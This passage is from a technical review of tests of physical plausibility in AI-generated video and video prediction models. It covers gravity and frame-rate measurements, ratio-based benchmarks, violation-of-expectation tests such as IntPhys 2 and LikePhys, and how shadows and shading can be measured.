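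Generated videos tend to run slowly. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the frame rate at which the motion in a video would have its natural speed. On 4,000 real clips with known frame rates, the network was wrong by 3.5 frames per second on average. They applied it to videos that 17 model configurations had made from 100 descriptions, none of which mentioned speed. For all 17, the estimated natural rate was higher than the labelled one. Videos from Veo 3.1 Fast, labelled as 24 frames per second, would need to run at about 36 to look natural, and those from LTX-Video at about 47. *The Pulse of Motion* attributes the slowness to training collections that mix normal footage with slow motion and time-lapse without recording which is which.

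Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether slow motion explains the weak gravity in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. They gave six models a rendered image of a ball between 0.5 and 4 m above the ground, then calculated g as 2h/t² from the height h and the time of impact t. The models' averages ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², close to the Moon's 1.6 m/s². At 1.8 m/s², the average for a five-billion-parameter version of Wan, a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall 2 m, compared with 0.64 seconds on Earth.

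The frame-rate network estimates that motion in videos from the same version of Wan is about 1.37 times too slow. That would reduce the apparent g only to about 5.2 m/s², so average slow motion explains part of the shortfall, though the two studies used different scenes.

An unknown scale could have the same effect. If everything in the picture were 5.4 times as large as it looks, a ball that appeared to accelerate downwards at 1.8 m/s² would be falling under normal gravity. Film-makers use this when they slow down footage of a collapsing miniature to make it look like a full-sized building. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore added the height, the ball's diameter and the camera's distance to the text prompt. Wan's average acceleration rose only to 2.1 m/s², and Veo 3's fell from 2.3 to 1.6 m/s².

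They also used 30 of the 75 videos to calculate how many times too slow each model was on average (between 2.1 and 2.8), then sped up the other 45 by that factor. The average g rose to between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but single clips from Veo 3 still ranged from 1.3 to 29.1. A fixed error in frame rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, though an error that varies from clip to clip still might be. The Pulse of Motion found that the natural frame rate typically varied by 25 to 52 per cent between videos from the same model. Because g changes with the square of the speed, a clip that runs 35 per cent faster than another gives a value of g that is 82 per cent higher.

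### Comparing two objects in the same video

Two objects in the same video can be compared even if its playback speed varies. Thozhiyoor and colleagues put two identical balls at different heights in one picture, at the same distance from the camera, and asked for a video in which both drop at the same time. At every moment, both balls should have fallen the same distance, whatever the scale, frame rate or value of g.

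In videos from Veo 3, the upper ball took on average 6.7 frames (more than a quarter of a second) longer than the lower one to fall the same distance. The upper ball was also late in videos from the larger versions of Cosmos and Wan, by 4.0 and 2.2 frames, but it came down too early in videos from the smaller versions. Changing a video's playback speed would not make the two fall times equal.

In September 2026, the same team published *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a test that extended the idea to eight phenomena. Most of their work went into filming pairs of objects carefully enough that a crooked ramp or an uneven release could not be mistaken for a violation of physics. They recorded more than 750 videos, kept 401 scenes, and edited the backgrounds of some of them to bring the total to 529. They gave each of six models the first frame of a scene and a description.

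| Phenomenon | Difference between the two objects | Required relation | Real video | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | Height | Ratio of heights = ratio of times squared | 0.93 | Wan 2.2 (14B), 0.54 |
| Bouncing | Height | Both rebound to the same share of their height | 0.98 | Wan 2.2 (14B), 0.50 |
| Sliding | Mass | Both arrive together | 0.96 | Gemini Omni Flash, 0.85 |
| Rolling | Solid or hollow | The hollow cylinder takes longer, by a known ratio | 0.94 | Gemini Omni Flash, 0.78 |
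| Pendulums | Length | Ratio of periods = square root of ratio of lengths | 0.90 | Gemini Omni Flash, 0.55 |
| Springs | Mass | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.88 | Veo 3.1, 0.38 |
| Projectiles | Starting height | The ball from higher up lands farther away | 1.00 | Veo 3.1, 0.25 |
| Collisions | Ball's height or block's mass | A faster ball pushes its block farther; a heavier block moves less | 1.00 | Cosmos-2.5 (2B), 0.07 |

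For the first six phenomena, the law gives a quantity F that should be equal for both objects, such as h/t² in free fall. The score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂|/(|F₁| + |F₂|)

If two blocks should arrive together but one takes 1.0 second and the other 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of videos with the objects in the right order. Wan 2.2 (14B) had the highest overall average, 0.42, followed by Gemini Omni Flash with 0.41 and Veo 3.1 with 0.38. All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality.

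These averages don't measure the typical size of an error, because a video scores zero if its objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. In collisions, for example, a model that pushed the two blocks by random distances would get the order right about half the time, so scores of 0.07 and below must come mostly from videos in which the blocks didn't move, moved equally far or weren't properly pushed. Some of the team's examples show balls jumping onto the blocks instead of moving them.

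The high scores also need careful interpretation. A model can do well on the sliding test by moving both blocks in the same way, without understanding why mass makes no difference. The rolling test has nearly the same weakness. Even with a very thin wall, the hollow cylinder should take only about 15 per cent longer than the solid one, and two cylinders that rolled identically would score at least 0.93, about as much as the real recordings. These weaknesses may help explain why Gemini Omni Flash does best on these two tests but scores only 0.30 on free fall.

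Camera movement is unlikely to have caused the low scores. When the team added artificial pans and zooms to the real videos, most scores hardly changed. The exception was the projectile test, whose score dropped from 1.00 to 0.42 with a sideways pan of 10 per cent. The team also asked four vision-language models whether videos obeyed the required relation. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66 per cent of the time and the other three were right between 50 and 55 per cent of the time, so these models can't yet replace the measurements.

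### When depth cancels from a ratio

Ratios remove an unknown scale only if the scale stays the same throughout the measurement. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the distances an object has really fallen at two moments, Z₁ and Z₂ for its depths at those moments, and d₁ and d₂ for the distances in the image. The pinhole formula gives

d₁ = fY₁/Z₁ and d₂ = fY₂/Z₂

d₂/d₁ = (Y₂/Y₁) × (Z₁/Z₂)

The focal length f always cancels, but the depths cancel only if they are equal. To correct the ratio, a tester multiplies it by Z₂/Z₁. In the example from the first section, this turns 3.67 back into 4, since 3.67 × 1.20/1.10 ≈ 4. The first line assumes that the ball starts level with the camera, but the correction works for any straight path in front of a fixed camera.

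Cui and colleagues built this correction into PhysQ2QBench, published in November 2026. Any error in the depth ratio passes directly into the result, so their average depth error of 4.6 per cent could turn a true ratio of 4 into about 3.8 or 4.2. The benchmark contains 23 tasks, from pendulums to connected vessels, with questions of increasing difficulty about the same scenes, such as whether a released ball falls, whether it lands later if it starts higher, and whether the lower of two balls lands first. The last two levels compare measured ratios with those the law predicts, first for one object over time and then between two objects. The score for a ratio is the smaller of the measured and predicted values divided by the larger. In one clip of a slider on a ramp, the distance ratio was 31 per cent too small, giving a score of 0.69.

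On tasks about motion and energy, Seedance 2.5 scored 0.74 for single objects and 0.67 for pairs, and MiniMax-H3 scored 0.71 and 0.62. The other six models scored between 0.28 and 0.57. A dropped ball should fall four times as far in twice the time. A video that showed it falling at constant speed, and so only twice as far, would score 0.5. Most of the six models therefore did no better than a video with this crude error.

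Across all subjects, pairs scored lower than single objects in 42 of 48 comparisons, partly because models make the objects in a scene behave too much alike. This happened in about three-quarters of the videos from both Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3. Cui and colleagues measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the predicted contrast remained. The median was 0.33 for Seedance, so a fall that should take twice as long as another would typically take only 1.26 times as long. For MiniMax, it would take 1.12 times as long. This supports the suspicion that identical motion inflates some of the Principia scores.

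### Wider sets of measurements

Two tests from October 2026 apply direct measurement to many more phenomena. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, designed 40 tasks, mostly around quantities that can be measured without converting to metres or seconds. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g and reaches a height of v²/4g, so its height should be a quarter of its range whatever the speed and gravity. If a wheel rolls without slipping, its forward speed should equal its rate of turning times its radius, and both can be measured in pixels per frame.

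Eight models generated four videos for each task, 1,280 in all. A vision-language model first checks that the objects stay recognisable. This check counts for 15 per cent of the score and the physical measurements for the other 85 per cent, but the measurements count only for videos that pass the check. Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. CogVideoX 1.5 came last with 18.8.

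All the free-fall videos passed the visual check, yet their average score was 26.6. Since the check contributed at least 12 points, the models earned only about 14 to 17 per cent of the marks for physics. This is strong evidence that slow motion is not the full explanation, because the task tests only whether distance grows with the square of time, and steady slow motion doesn't change that. Here too, models did better when two objects should behave alike. Videos of blocks of different mass, which should slide down together, averaged about 63, while videos of a race between a solid sphere and a hoop, which the sphere should win, averaged about 28.

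To check their measurements, the team made 480 simple animations that obey the laws. These scored 97.5 for physics on average, though flat animations are easier to track than generated video. The measurements ordered pairs of generated videos as a human rater did in 52 per cent of cases, counting ties. The figure was 43 per cent for a vision-language model and only 57 per cent for a second set of human ratings, so the measurements came fairly close to human agreement, which was itself low.

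*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is broader still, with 600 scene descriptions and 46 measures, 25 of them physical. For 17 of the physical measures, specialised networks estimate quantities such as depth, position and speed. A vision-language model scores four more, which cover phenomena such as materials changing state, and the last four combine both methods. Six models generated videos from text alone and from text with an image.

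Scores for mechanics and conservation laws, which cover static stability, forces, momentum and energy, ranged from 19 to 30 out of 100. Those for speed, rotation and the persistence of objects ranged from 48 to 61. Seedance 2.5, working from text, scored 92 for following the description and 30 for mechanics. The gap between the two groups of scores fits the WorldBench finding that motion can look right but have the wrong acceleration. However, its size depends on thresholds that the team set by hand to convert measurements into scores, and a stricter threshold for speed would narrow it.

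PVBench also gives a good reason to score videos by measurement rather than with a language model. When Chen and colleagues scored the same physical measures both ways, the numerical scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, while the language model's scores had a correlation of only 0.14. The language model gave full marks in 74 per cent of cases.

### Which explanations each design excludes

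| Measurement | Unknown scale | Steady slow motion | Speed that changes within a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| g in m/s² (WorldBench) | Excluded by the checkerboard | Not excluded for models given one image | Not excluded |
| Distance ratio for one object (PhysQ2QBench) | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Ratio of two fall times (Principia) | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Time for two balls to fall equally far (2025 study) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

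Slow motion is harder to excuse in WorldBench models that received several opening frames, because the acceleration can be worked out from those frames. The last column matters less than the others because the natural frame rate varied by only 10 to 17 per cent within a video, though this could still lower a ratio score somewhat.

All of these designs are open to tracking error, so testers have to measure it. Random errors of a pixel or two would widen the spread of measured g, but they would not pull the average far below 9.81 m/s² for nearly every image-to-video model. The WorldBench method's estimates had a spread of about 0.4 m/s² on real clips and 1.9 to 4.8 m/s² on Cosmos continuations of real drops. However, a generated ball may change shape or briefly vanish, which makes it harder to track than a real one. In the 2025 study, the team checked results above 50 m/s² by hand and removed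 those where the tracker had failed, but it does not describe doing the same for very low values.

A delayed fall can also look like weak gravity. The formula 2h/t² uses only the time of impact, so if a ball hangs in the air for half a second and then falls 2 m normally, g appears to be 3.1 m/s². In the two-ball test, a delay to one ball would look like unequal gravity. Hanging in the air is also a physical error, since nothing holds the ball up, but it differs from falling at the wrong rate. PhysQ2QBench separates the two errors by timing the fall from the moment of release.

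## Testing whether models prefer possible events to impossible ones

Measuring size, gravity or overlap requires the model to generate a video, so a badly drawn ball or a tracking error can hide what the model has learned about motion. Another kind of test gives the model existing videos and measures how well it predicts them. If the model consistently predicts possible events better than matching impossible ones, it must have learned some regularity that separates the two, though not necessarily a physical one.

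### From infants to matched videos

Developmental psychologists designed the violation-of-expectation test for infants, who can't answer questions. An infant watches two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Psychologists take longer looking at the impossible scene as a sign of surprise, and therefore as evidence that the infant expected the ball to reappear. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman used the method with five-month-olds in 1985. Infants may also look longer for reasons unrelated to physics, for example because one scene is busier. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) points out that experimenters reduce this risk by familiarizing infants with the scene in earlier trials.

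Researchers can match the scenes much more closely when they test AI systems, because a simulator can render two videos that differ only in one event. IntPhys, a test by Riochet and colleagues, arranges its videos in sets of four, and so does its successor, IntPhys 2. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way.

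| | Ball continues straight | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

A model that predicts straight motion more easily, whatever is in the way, gets the first row right and the second row wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. To score higher, it has to take the brick into account.

### How to compute surprise

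For a model that predicts what comes next, surprise is the size of the prediction error. Garrido and colleagues measured it for V-JEPA, the latent-prediction system from Yann LeCun's group at Meta, with the formula

S = ‖p(f(frames seen so far)) − g(frames that follow)‖₁

Here f turns the frames seen so far into a representation, p predicts the representation of the next frames, and g computes the actual representation of those frames. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. If a representation had only three numbers, and the model predicted 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 when the true values were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, the surprise would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4. The program moves through the video two frames at a time and averages the surprise.

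The same formula works for a model that predicts pixels if pixel values replace the representation. Garrido and colleagues used VideoMAEv2, which predicts small patches of the picture after normalising each one. Normalising usually removes a patch's average brightness and contrast, so this model would be poor at detecting a surface that is simply too dark.

Diffusion models need another method, since many of them take only text and don't continue a video. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, add random noise ε to a finished video x and have the model estimate that noise. The denoising loss is

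L(x) = the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²

where ε̂ is the model's estimate and the average covers ten noise levels. Diffusion models learn by reducing this loss on their training videos, and mathematically it serves as an approximate stand-in for likelihood, with a lower loss meaning a more likely video. Unlike V-JEPA, the model receives a noisy version of every frame, including those after the event, so the loss measures how well the whole video fits together.

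The differences in surprise can be tiny. In the IntPhys videos about object permanence (the rule that objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish), V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The typical difference within a pair was 0.008, which is less than 2 per cent of the total and less than the variation between scenes. Matched pairs make this difference measurable because both videos contain the same objects and background. When Garrido and colleagues judged videos one at a time, they got better results from the highest surprise in each video than from the average.

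### V-JEPA on the first IntPhys

V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of the IntPhys pairs. It had been trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos, many of them tutorials, and not to detect impossible events. On IntPhys's private test videos, it did at least as well as people whom Riochet and colleagues had recruited online. VideoMAEv2 stayed close to chance, as did two vision-language models asked to pick the impossible video. Garrido and colleagues conclude that prediction in a learned representation is enough to acquire some intuitive physics, without built-in knowledge about objects.

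Accuracy was much lower on two other tests, at 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. It also depended on the kind of event. On GRASP, five trained versions averaged 98 per cent on whether objects need support and 75 per cent on gravity, compared with 58 and 55 per cent for untrained networks. The trained versions did not reliably beat untrained networks on collisions, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or whether objects keep their colour. Untrained networks sometimes beat chance on GRASP by using differences unrelated to physics, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than on IntPhys.

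Garrido and colleagues think the trouble with interactions comes mainly from the low frame rate. At five frames per second, the football from the earlier examples moves 20 cm between frames when it rolls at 1 m per second. This is nearly its own width, so the moment of contact can fall between two frames. They also suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos.

The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique tutorial videos, repeated many times, still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys, while a version trained only on short clips of hand movements scored almost at chance.

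The weak result for VideoMAEv2 does not show that training on pixels fails in general. Bordes and colleagues later tested Cosmos, which generates video by predicting a compressed code that another network turns back into pixels. It scored 85 per cent on the original IntPhys, close to the 87 per cent scored by V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. HunyuanVideo, a diffusion model, preferred the possible video in about 70 per cent of pairs when Yuan and colleagues applied their method to IntPhys. These results weaken the evidence for LeCun's view that models should not predict pixels, though V-JEPA still has the highest score.

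### IntPhys 2

Because V-JEPA had nearly solved the first test, Meta released a harder one, IntPhys 2, in June 2025. It has 1,416 videos, rendered in a game engine with realistic light and moving shadows. It tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden (permanence), keep their shape and structure (immutability), move along unbroken paths (continuity) and don't pass through each other (solidity). The object goes out of view in every scene, often because the camera turns away and back.

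The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Three people rated each video on its own, and their majority verdict is the result for that video.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
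| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main-set scores are biased in the models' favour, since Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran each model once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 per cent, or 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. Models that compute surprise also had the easier task of comparing two videos, while people judged single videos. When these models had to judge single videos too, their scores were even closer to chance.

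A low score on this test may reflect limited memory more than a poor understanding of physics. V-JEPA takes in 16 frames at a time, which cover three seconds at its usual rate. If a ball stays behind a wall for longer than that, the window no longer includes the ball going in, so its failure to come out can't raise the prediction error. Sampling frames further apart lengthens the window but makes the motion jerkier. Bordes and colleagues deliberately hid objects for long periods, and they name memory as a notable reason for the drop from 98 to 54 per cent. But the drop does show that V-JEPA's success on the first test depended on its simple scenes.

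Meta's *Leaderboard* ranks submissions on the 344 held-out videos, whose correct answers are kept private so that developers can't train on them. The near-chance scores in the table are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The highest score claimed so far is 93.3 per cent, for GEOPHYS, the method that Internò and colleagues also used to choose among generated videos, but that figure needs closer examination.

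### LikePhys

LikePhys applies the same idea to text-to-video diffusion models. Yuan and colleagues simulated twelve simple scenarios in four areas (rigid bodies, cloth, fluids and shadows), each in ten variations with different objects, textures or settings. Every variation has possible videos and impossible ones that differ from them in a single violation. Both videos in a pair receive the same noise, and a model makes an error when its loss for the possible video is not lower than its loss for the impossible one. The overall measure is the plausibility preference error:

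PPE = (1/R) × Σ [errors in variation r / (M × N)]

R is the number of variations, and M and N are the numbers of possible and impossible videos in a variation, so each variation has M × N pairs. Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, and lower is better. The table shows the average error of all twelve models and the individual errors of three of them, in per cent.

| Scenario | One of its violations | Average of 12 models | HunyuanVideo | Wan2.1-14B | CogVideoX-2B |
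|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls collide | One passes through the other | 48 | 33 | 42 | 40 |
| Ball drops | It bounces too high | 53 | 52 | 57 | 38 |
| Block slides down a ramp | It hovers above the ramp | 49 | 25 | 62 | 60 |
| Pendulum swings | The bob disappears for a time | 50 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| Cube hits a pile of balls | Objects float | 59 | 50 | 43 | 83 |
| Cloth drapes over a cylinder | It sinks into the cylinder | 45 | 36 | 63 | 36 |
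| Cloth waves in the wind | Parts of it freeze | 66 | 77 | 34 | 81 |
| Water runs from a tap | It changes colour | 46 | 38 | 56 | 36 |
| Droplet falls | It rises | 46 | 40 | 15 | 50 |
| River flows | An invisible wall blocks it | 51 | 68 | 64 | 40 |
| Orbit Shadow | The shadow leaves its object | 39 | 38 | 17 | 18 |
| Moving Shadow | The shadow falls on the ceiling | 45 | 44 | 60 | 32 |
| All scenarios | | 50 | 44 | 44 | 48 |

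As a group, the twelve models do no better than guessing. HunyuanVideo has the lowest average, 43.6 per cent, and AnimateDiff the highest, 60.8 per cent. Newer and larger models generally do better, although the larger CogVideoX does slightly worse than the smaller one.

Guessing can't explain some of the error rates. Eight of the twelve models preferred the impossible waving cloth in more than three-quarters of pairs, so something in the videos was biasing them towards the wrong choice. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible videos are easier to model. A cloth that partly freezes has less motion to reconstruct, which can lower the model's loss even though real cloth never does this. The same bias could help a model when the impossible video is the more complicated one, so an error rate well below 50 per cent isn't always evidence of physical knowledge.

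Several violations concern apparent size. In some videos a falling ball changes radius in mid-air, and in others a block grows or shrinks on its way down. When Yuan and colleagues regrouped the results by physical law, models were more reliable on constant size and shape, and on shadows, than on the order of events in time.

To test whether these preferences relate to the videos that models generate, the team had each model make 120 videos of the same scenarios, and people rated their physics from 1 to 5. The ranking by error had a Kendall correlation of 0.44 with the human ranking, so the two rankings agreed on about 72 per cent of all pairs of models. Three automatic graders, vision-language models that score the generated videos, had correlations of 0.39 (VideoPhy), 0.33 (Qwen2.5-VL) and −0.09 (VideoPhy2). LikePhys matched the human ranking best without using any generated videos, but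 with only twelve models, its lead over VideoPhy amounts to about two pairs in 66. The error was almost unrelated to how attractive a model's videos were (a correlation of −0.05), so it measures something other than visual quality. However, calculating it requires access to a model's noise estimates, so it cannot be used on closed commercial systems such as Veo.

### The two shadow scenarios

LikePhys is one of the few tests of possible and impossible events that include light. In the impossible videos, a shadow vanishes, jumps to another place, has the wrong shape or falls on the ceiling, and some videos show the frames in scrambled order. Wan2.1-14B erred on 16.7 per cent of pairs in Orbit Shadow but on 60 per cent in Moving Shadow. These percentages fit 10 errors in 60 pairs and 30 in 50. Guessing on 50 pairs would give a result at least as far from an even split as 30 errors about one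 time in five, so the Moving Shadow result is compatible with no preference. In Orbit Shadow, 10 errors in 60 is far fewer than guessing would be likely to produce.

CogVideoX1.5 showed the same split, with 23 and 62 per cent, while the two original CogVideoX models did well on both scenarios. LTX preferred the impossible video in 75 per cent of the Orbit Shadow pairs. If these models had a general grasp of how objects block light, their results should vary much less between two scenes that each contain one object and its shadow.

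It is hard to say why Moving Shadow is more difficult, because the paper's descriptions conflict. It defines Moving Shadow as an object moving under a fixed light, but its text prompt describes a light moving around an object. It defines Orbit Shadow as a shadow circling an object under fixed lighting, which requires the object or the camera to move, and the prompt describes a moving camera. Internò and colleagues, who reuse the videos, appear to attach the camera label to Moving Shadow instead. The prompt's wording probably matters little, since Yuan and colleagues tried eight wordings in four scenarios and found no significant change.

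The paper is also inconsistent about how shadows rank among the four areas. In the main text, optical effects have the lowest errors, but in a figure caption they fall in between and fluids have the highest. The published results support the main text, with average errors of about 42 per cent for shadows, 48 for fluids, 52 for rigid bodies and 56 for cloth. None of the violations is subtle, though, so a test of light direction is needed for errors such as a shadow that points 20 degrees away from where the lamp would put it, or shading that stays the same as a ball moves out from under a lamp.

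### Surprise at something other than the violation

A ball that jumps across the screen breaks a law of physics, but it also changes the pixels suddenly, in a way that is rare in ordinary video. A model might react to the sudden change without representing a ball. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, altered videos from IntPhys and GRASP to try to separate reactions to impossible physics from reactions to unusual pixel changes. Mirroring a video left to right keeps it physically possible. Turning it upside down or playing it backwards makes it impossible if gravity or momentum is involved. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of the motion.

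On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as it should for a system with some knowledge of gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98 per cent, only the mirrored videos raised its surprise, even though they are physically plausible. This is especially odd because Garrido and colleagues list random mirroring among the steps in V-JEPA's training, so mirrored scenes should have been familiar. Hu and colleagues reported these results in a conference abstract that does not give effect sizes, but the results do show that a model can score highly on IntPhys and still show higher surprise for the wrong videos.

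Another approach checks where in the picture the surprise comes from. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked when the possible and impossible versions of an object first differ, and the patches of the picture where they differ. They then compared surprise over the whole picture with surprise in those patches. If V-JEPA predicts that a ball will come out from behind a screen and it doesn't, the extra surprise should appear where the ball is missing rather than in an unrelated part of the background.

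The two measures can disagree in either direction. In one pair, the impossible video was more surprising by 0.069 in the marked patches but less surprising by 0.017 when averaged over the whole picture, which hid the correct response in the patches. In another, only the whole-picture measure was right. For one small V-JEPA model, early in its training on footage from cameras worn by children, the measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. That figure is not a reliable estimate for the large V-JEPA models, because the small model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure.

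The accuracies of fully trained models are more useful. On pairs that test continuity, another small model trained on children's footage scored about 80 per cent over the whole picture but only 54 per cent in the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The large V-JEPA model scored about 68 per cent over the whole picture and about 73 per cent in the marked patches, so its surprise on these pairs did come from the right part of the picture. All four models that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50 per cent by both measures on whether objects keep moving in the same direction.

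Measuring errors only at the marked place doesn't remove the preference for simple scenes. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models had larger errors there for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai think this may be because an object moves there only in the possible video, and motion is harder to predict than an empty background. The frozen cloth in LikePhys is a similar case. For a related problem in infant research, Xu and Cai cite a 2016 study by Yeung and colleagues, in which the places infants looked at revealed a sensitivity to unexpected events that their total looking time did not.

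GEOPHYS is another reason for caution, because it scores well on these tests without predicting any physics. It only measures how smoothly a still-image network's representations change during a video. With each of four such networks used alone, it chose correctly in 78 to 81 per cent of the LikePhys pairs, compared with 56 per cent for the best diffusion model. One of the four uses a fixed bank of edge filters modelled on early primate vision. It was right on 87 per cent of the Orbit Shadow pairs, against 83 per cent for Wan2.1-14B, so Wan's good result on that scenario is not strong evidence that it has learned how light makes shadows. Smoothness also can't distinguish a video from the same video in reverse, as Internò and colleagues acknowledge.

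On IntPhys 2, the same networks each scored between 59 and 62 per cent, slightly above V-JEPA 2. The claimed 93.3 per cent comes from combining them. Internò and colleagues say they take the answer of whichever of the four networks is most confident. But each network is right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the most confident one would have to be right almost every time the four disagreed. The number looks more like the share of pairs in which at least one network was right, and four independent random guesses would include a correct one 93.75 per cent of the time. The score for a majority vote is also uncertain. The main results give 77.5 per cent, but a breakdown by difficulty gives 69 to 70 per cent at every level. Four independent networks with these accuracies would reach about 66 per cent if ties were broken at random. Until someone reproduces the combined result, the single-network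 scores are safer to use, and by those scores IntPhys 2 is far from solved.

### Preferring a video and generating one

A model that always prefers possible videos to impossible ones may still fail to generate them. V-JEPA produces no pictures. A diffusion model does, but the test only compares the probabilities of two videos at a time. Suppose the model assigns the correct continuation of a video twice the probability of each of 1,000 impossible ones. Its error is zero because it prefers the correct video in every pair, but when it generates one of these continuations, it produces the correct one only 2 times in 1,002.

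HunyuanVideo shows a gap of this kind. It has the lowest average error in LikePhys and preferred the possible video in most IntPhys pairs, yet objects in its videos fell at an average of 0.9 m/s² in WorldBench's simulated drops, and it had the largest scale error in PDI-Bench. This comparison is only approximate because the model versions and scenes differ between tests. The correlation of 0.44 with human ratings of generated videos also suggests that the two abilities are related, but only loosely.

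Internò and colleagues argue that recognising a plausible video can be much easier than producing one, and their experiment with the generator MAGI-1 supports this. Using V-JEPA 2's surprise to choose among 16 continuations raised MAGI-1's score on the original Physics-IQ from 50.0 to 62.3, even though V-JEPA 2 is close to chance on IntPhys 2. Using the real recording to choose the highest-scoring continuation every time would have given 72.9, the maximum for any method of choosing among those continuations.

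The pairs also test much larger errors than generated videos often contain. A model may prefer a falling ball to a hovering one and still generate a ball that falls at half the right acceleration. A tester could check for this by pairing a normal fall with one at 5 m/s², then 7, then 9, until the preference disappears. Testers could do the same with a receding car that shrinks slightly too little, then compare the resulting threshold with the errors in the model's own videos.

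## Testing shading and shadows

The shadow errors in LikePhys are obvious. To detect smaller errors in shadows or shading, a tester has to measure the light itself. Fewer studies have tried this than have measured position, size or speed, and the most precise results are for still images.

### Why light is harder to measure than position or size

A ball's outline gives its position and width, and the outline stays the same if someone repaints the ball, dims the lamp or changes the camera's exposure. Brightness depends on all three. For a matte surface that follows Lambert's rule, the brightness a camera records is roughly

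I = E × ρ × (D cos θ + A)

Here E is the exposure, ρ the surface's reflectance, D the light that reaches a surface facing the lamp, θ the angle between the surface and the lamp, and A the light from the rest of the room. When the football from the earlier examples moved 2 m out from under a lamp, the light reaching its top fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. A camera that raised its exposure by a factor of 2.8 would record the top as bright as before.

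If the room adds no light, changing the exposure, the paint or the strength of the lamp doesn't change the relative brightness of points on the ball. The point facing the lamp is always twice as bright as a point tilted 60 degrees away from it. Light from the room lowers this ratio, to about 1.7 if A is a fifth of D. Most cameras also compress bright tones before saving a picture, and a typical curve turns a ratio of 2 into about 1.4. Neither effect moves the brightest point, so a tester can recover the direction of the light much more reliably than its strength.

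Comparing pixels with a reference video doesn't isolate shading errors, because a ball that is slightly out of place can change the pixels as much as a ball with the wrong shading. Physics-IQ's overlap measures record only where the brightness changes, not by how much.

### What a moving shadow reveals

A shadow can show how an object moves when the object's own image is ambiguous. The table gives two explanations for why a football's underside rises in the frame from 500 to 375 pixels below the horizon. The camera is the same as in the earlier examples. The ball starts on the floor at a depth of 3 m, and the light comes from straight above.

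| At the end of the movement | Ball has rolled back along the floor | Ball has risen into the air |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 m | 3 m |
| Height of its underside above the floor | 0 m | 0.375 m |
| Underside in the image, below the horizon | 375 pixels | 375 pixels |
| Shadow in the image, below the horizon | 375 pixels | 500 pixels |
| Width of the ball's image | 55 pixels | 73 pixels |

In 1997 Kersten, Mamassian and Knill published *Moving cast shadows induce apparent motion in depth*, which reports an experiment on how a shadow's motion affects the way viewers see a ball move. Kersten Lab's *Cast shadows, motion, and depth* describes the animation, in which a ball moves diagonally across the image of a box twice, along exactly the same path. The first time, its shadow also moves diagonally, parallel to the ball, and viewers see the ball slide along the floor to the back of the box. The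 second time, the shadow moves horizontally, and viewers see the ball rise above the floor.

The ball's image stays the same size throughout, which fits a ball that rises but not one that slides to the back, whose image should shrink with distance. Viewers still see the ball slide back, so in this animation the shadow affects what they see more than the size does. In another demonstration, a stationary green square seems to move in depth when its shadow moves.

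A moving shadow can also mean that the lamp is moving. According to Kersten Lab, people prefer to interpret the light as still, and extra clues that the lamp is moving don't help them see the ball's motion correctly. The shadow's effect gets weaker if the "shadow" is lighter than its surroundings, and it can weaken if the light comes from below, but the shadow doesn't have to match the object's shape. People therefore seem to interpret shadows using a few rough assumptions rather than by working out the optics. *The perception of cast shadows* (Mamassian, Knill and Kersten) found that shadows matter most to people for judging where objects are in relation to their background, especially when the shadow moves.

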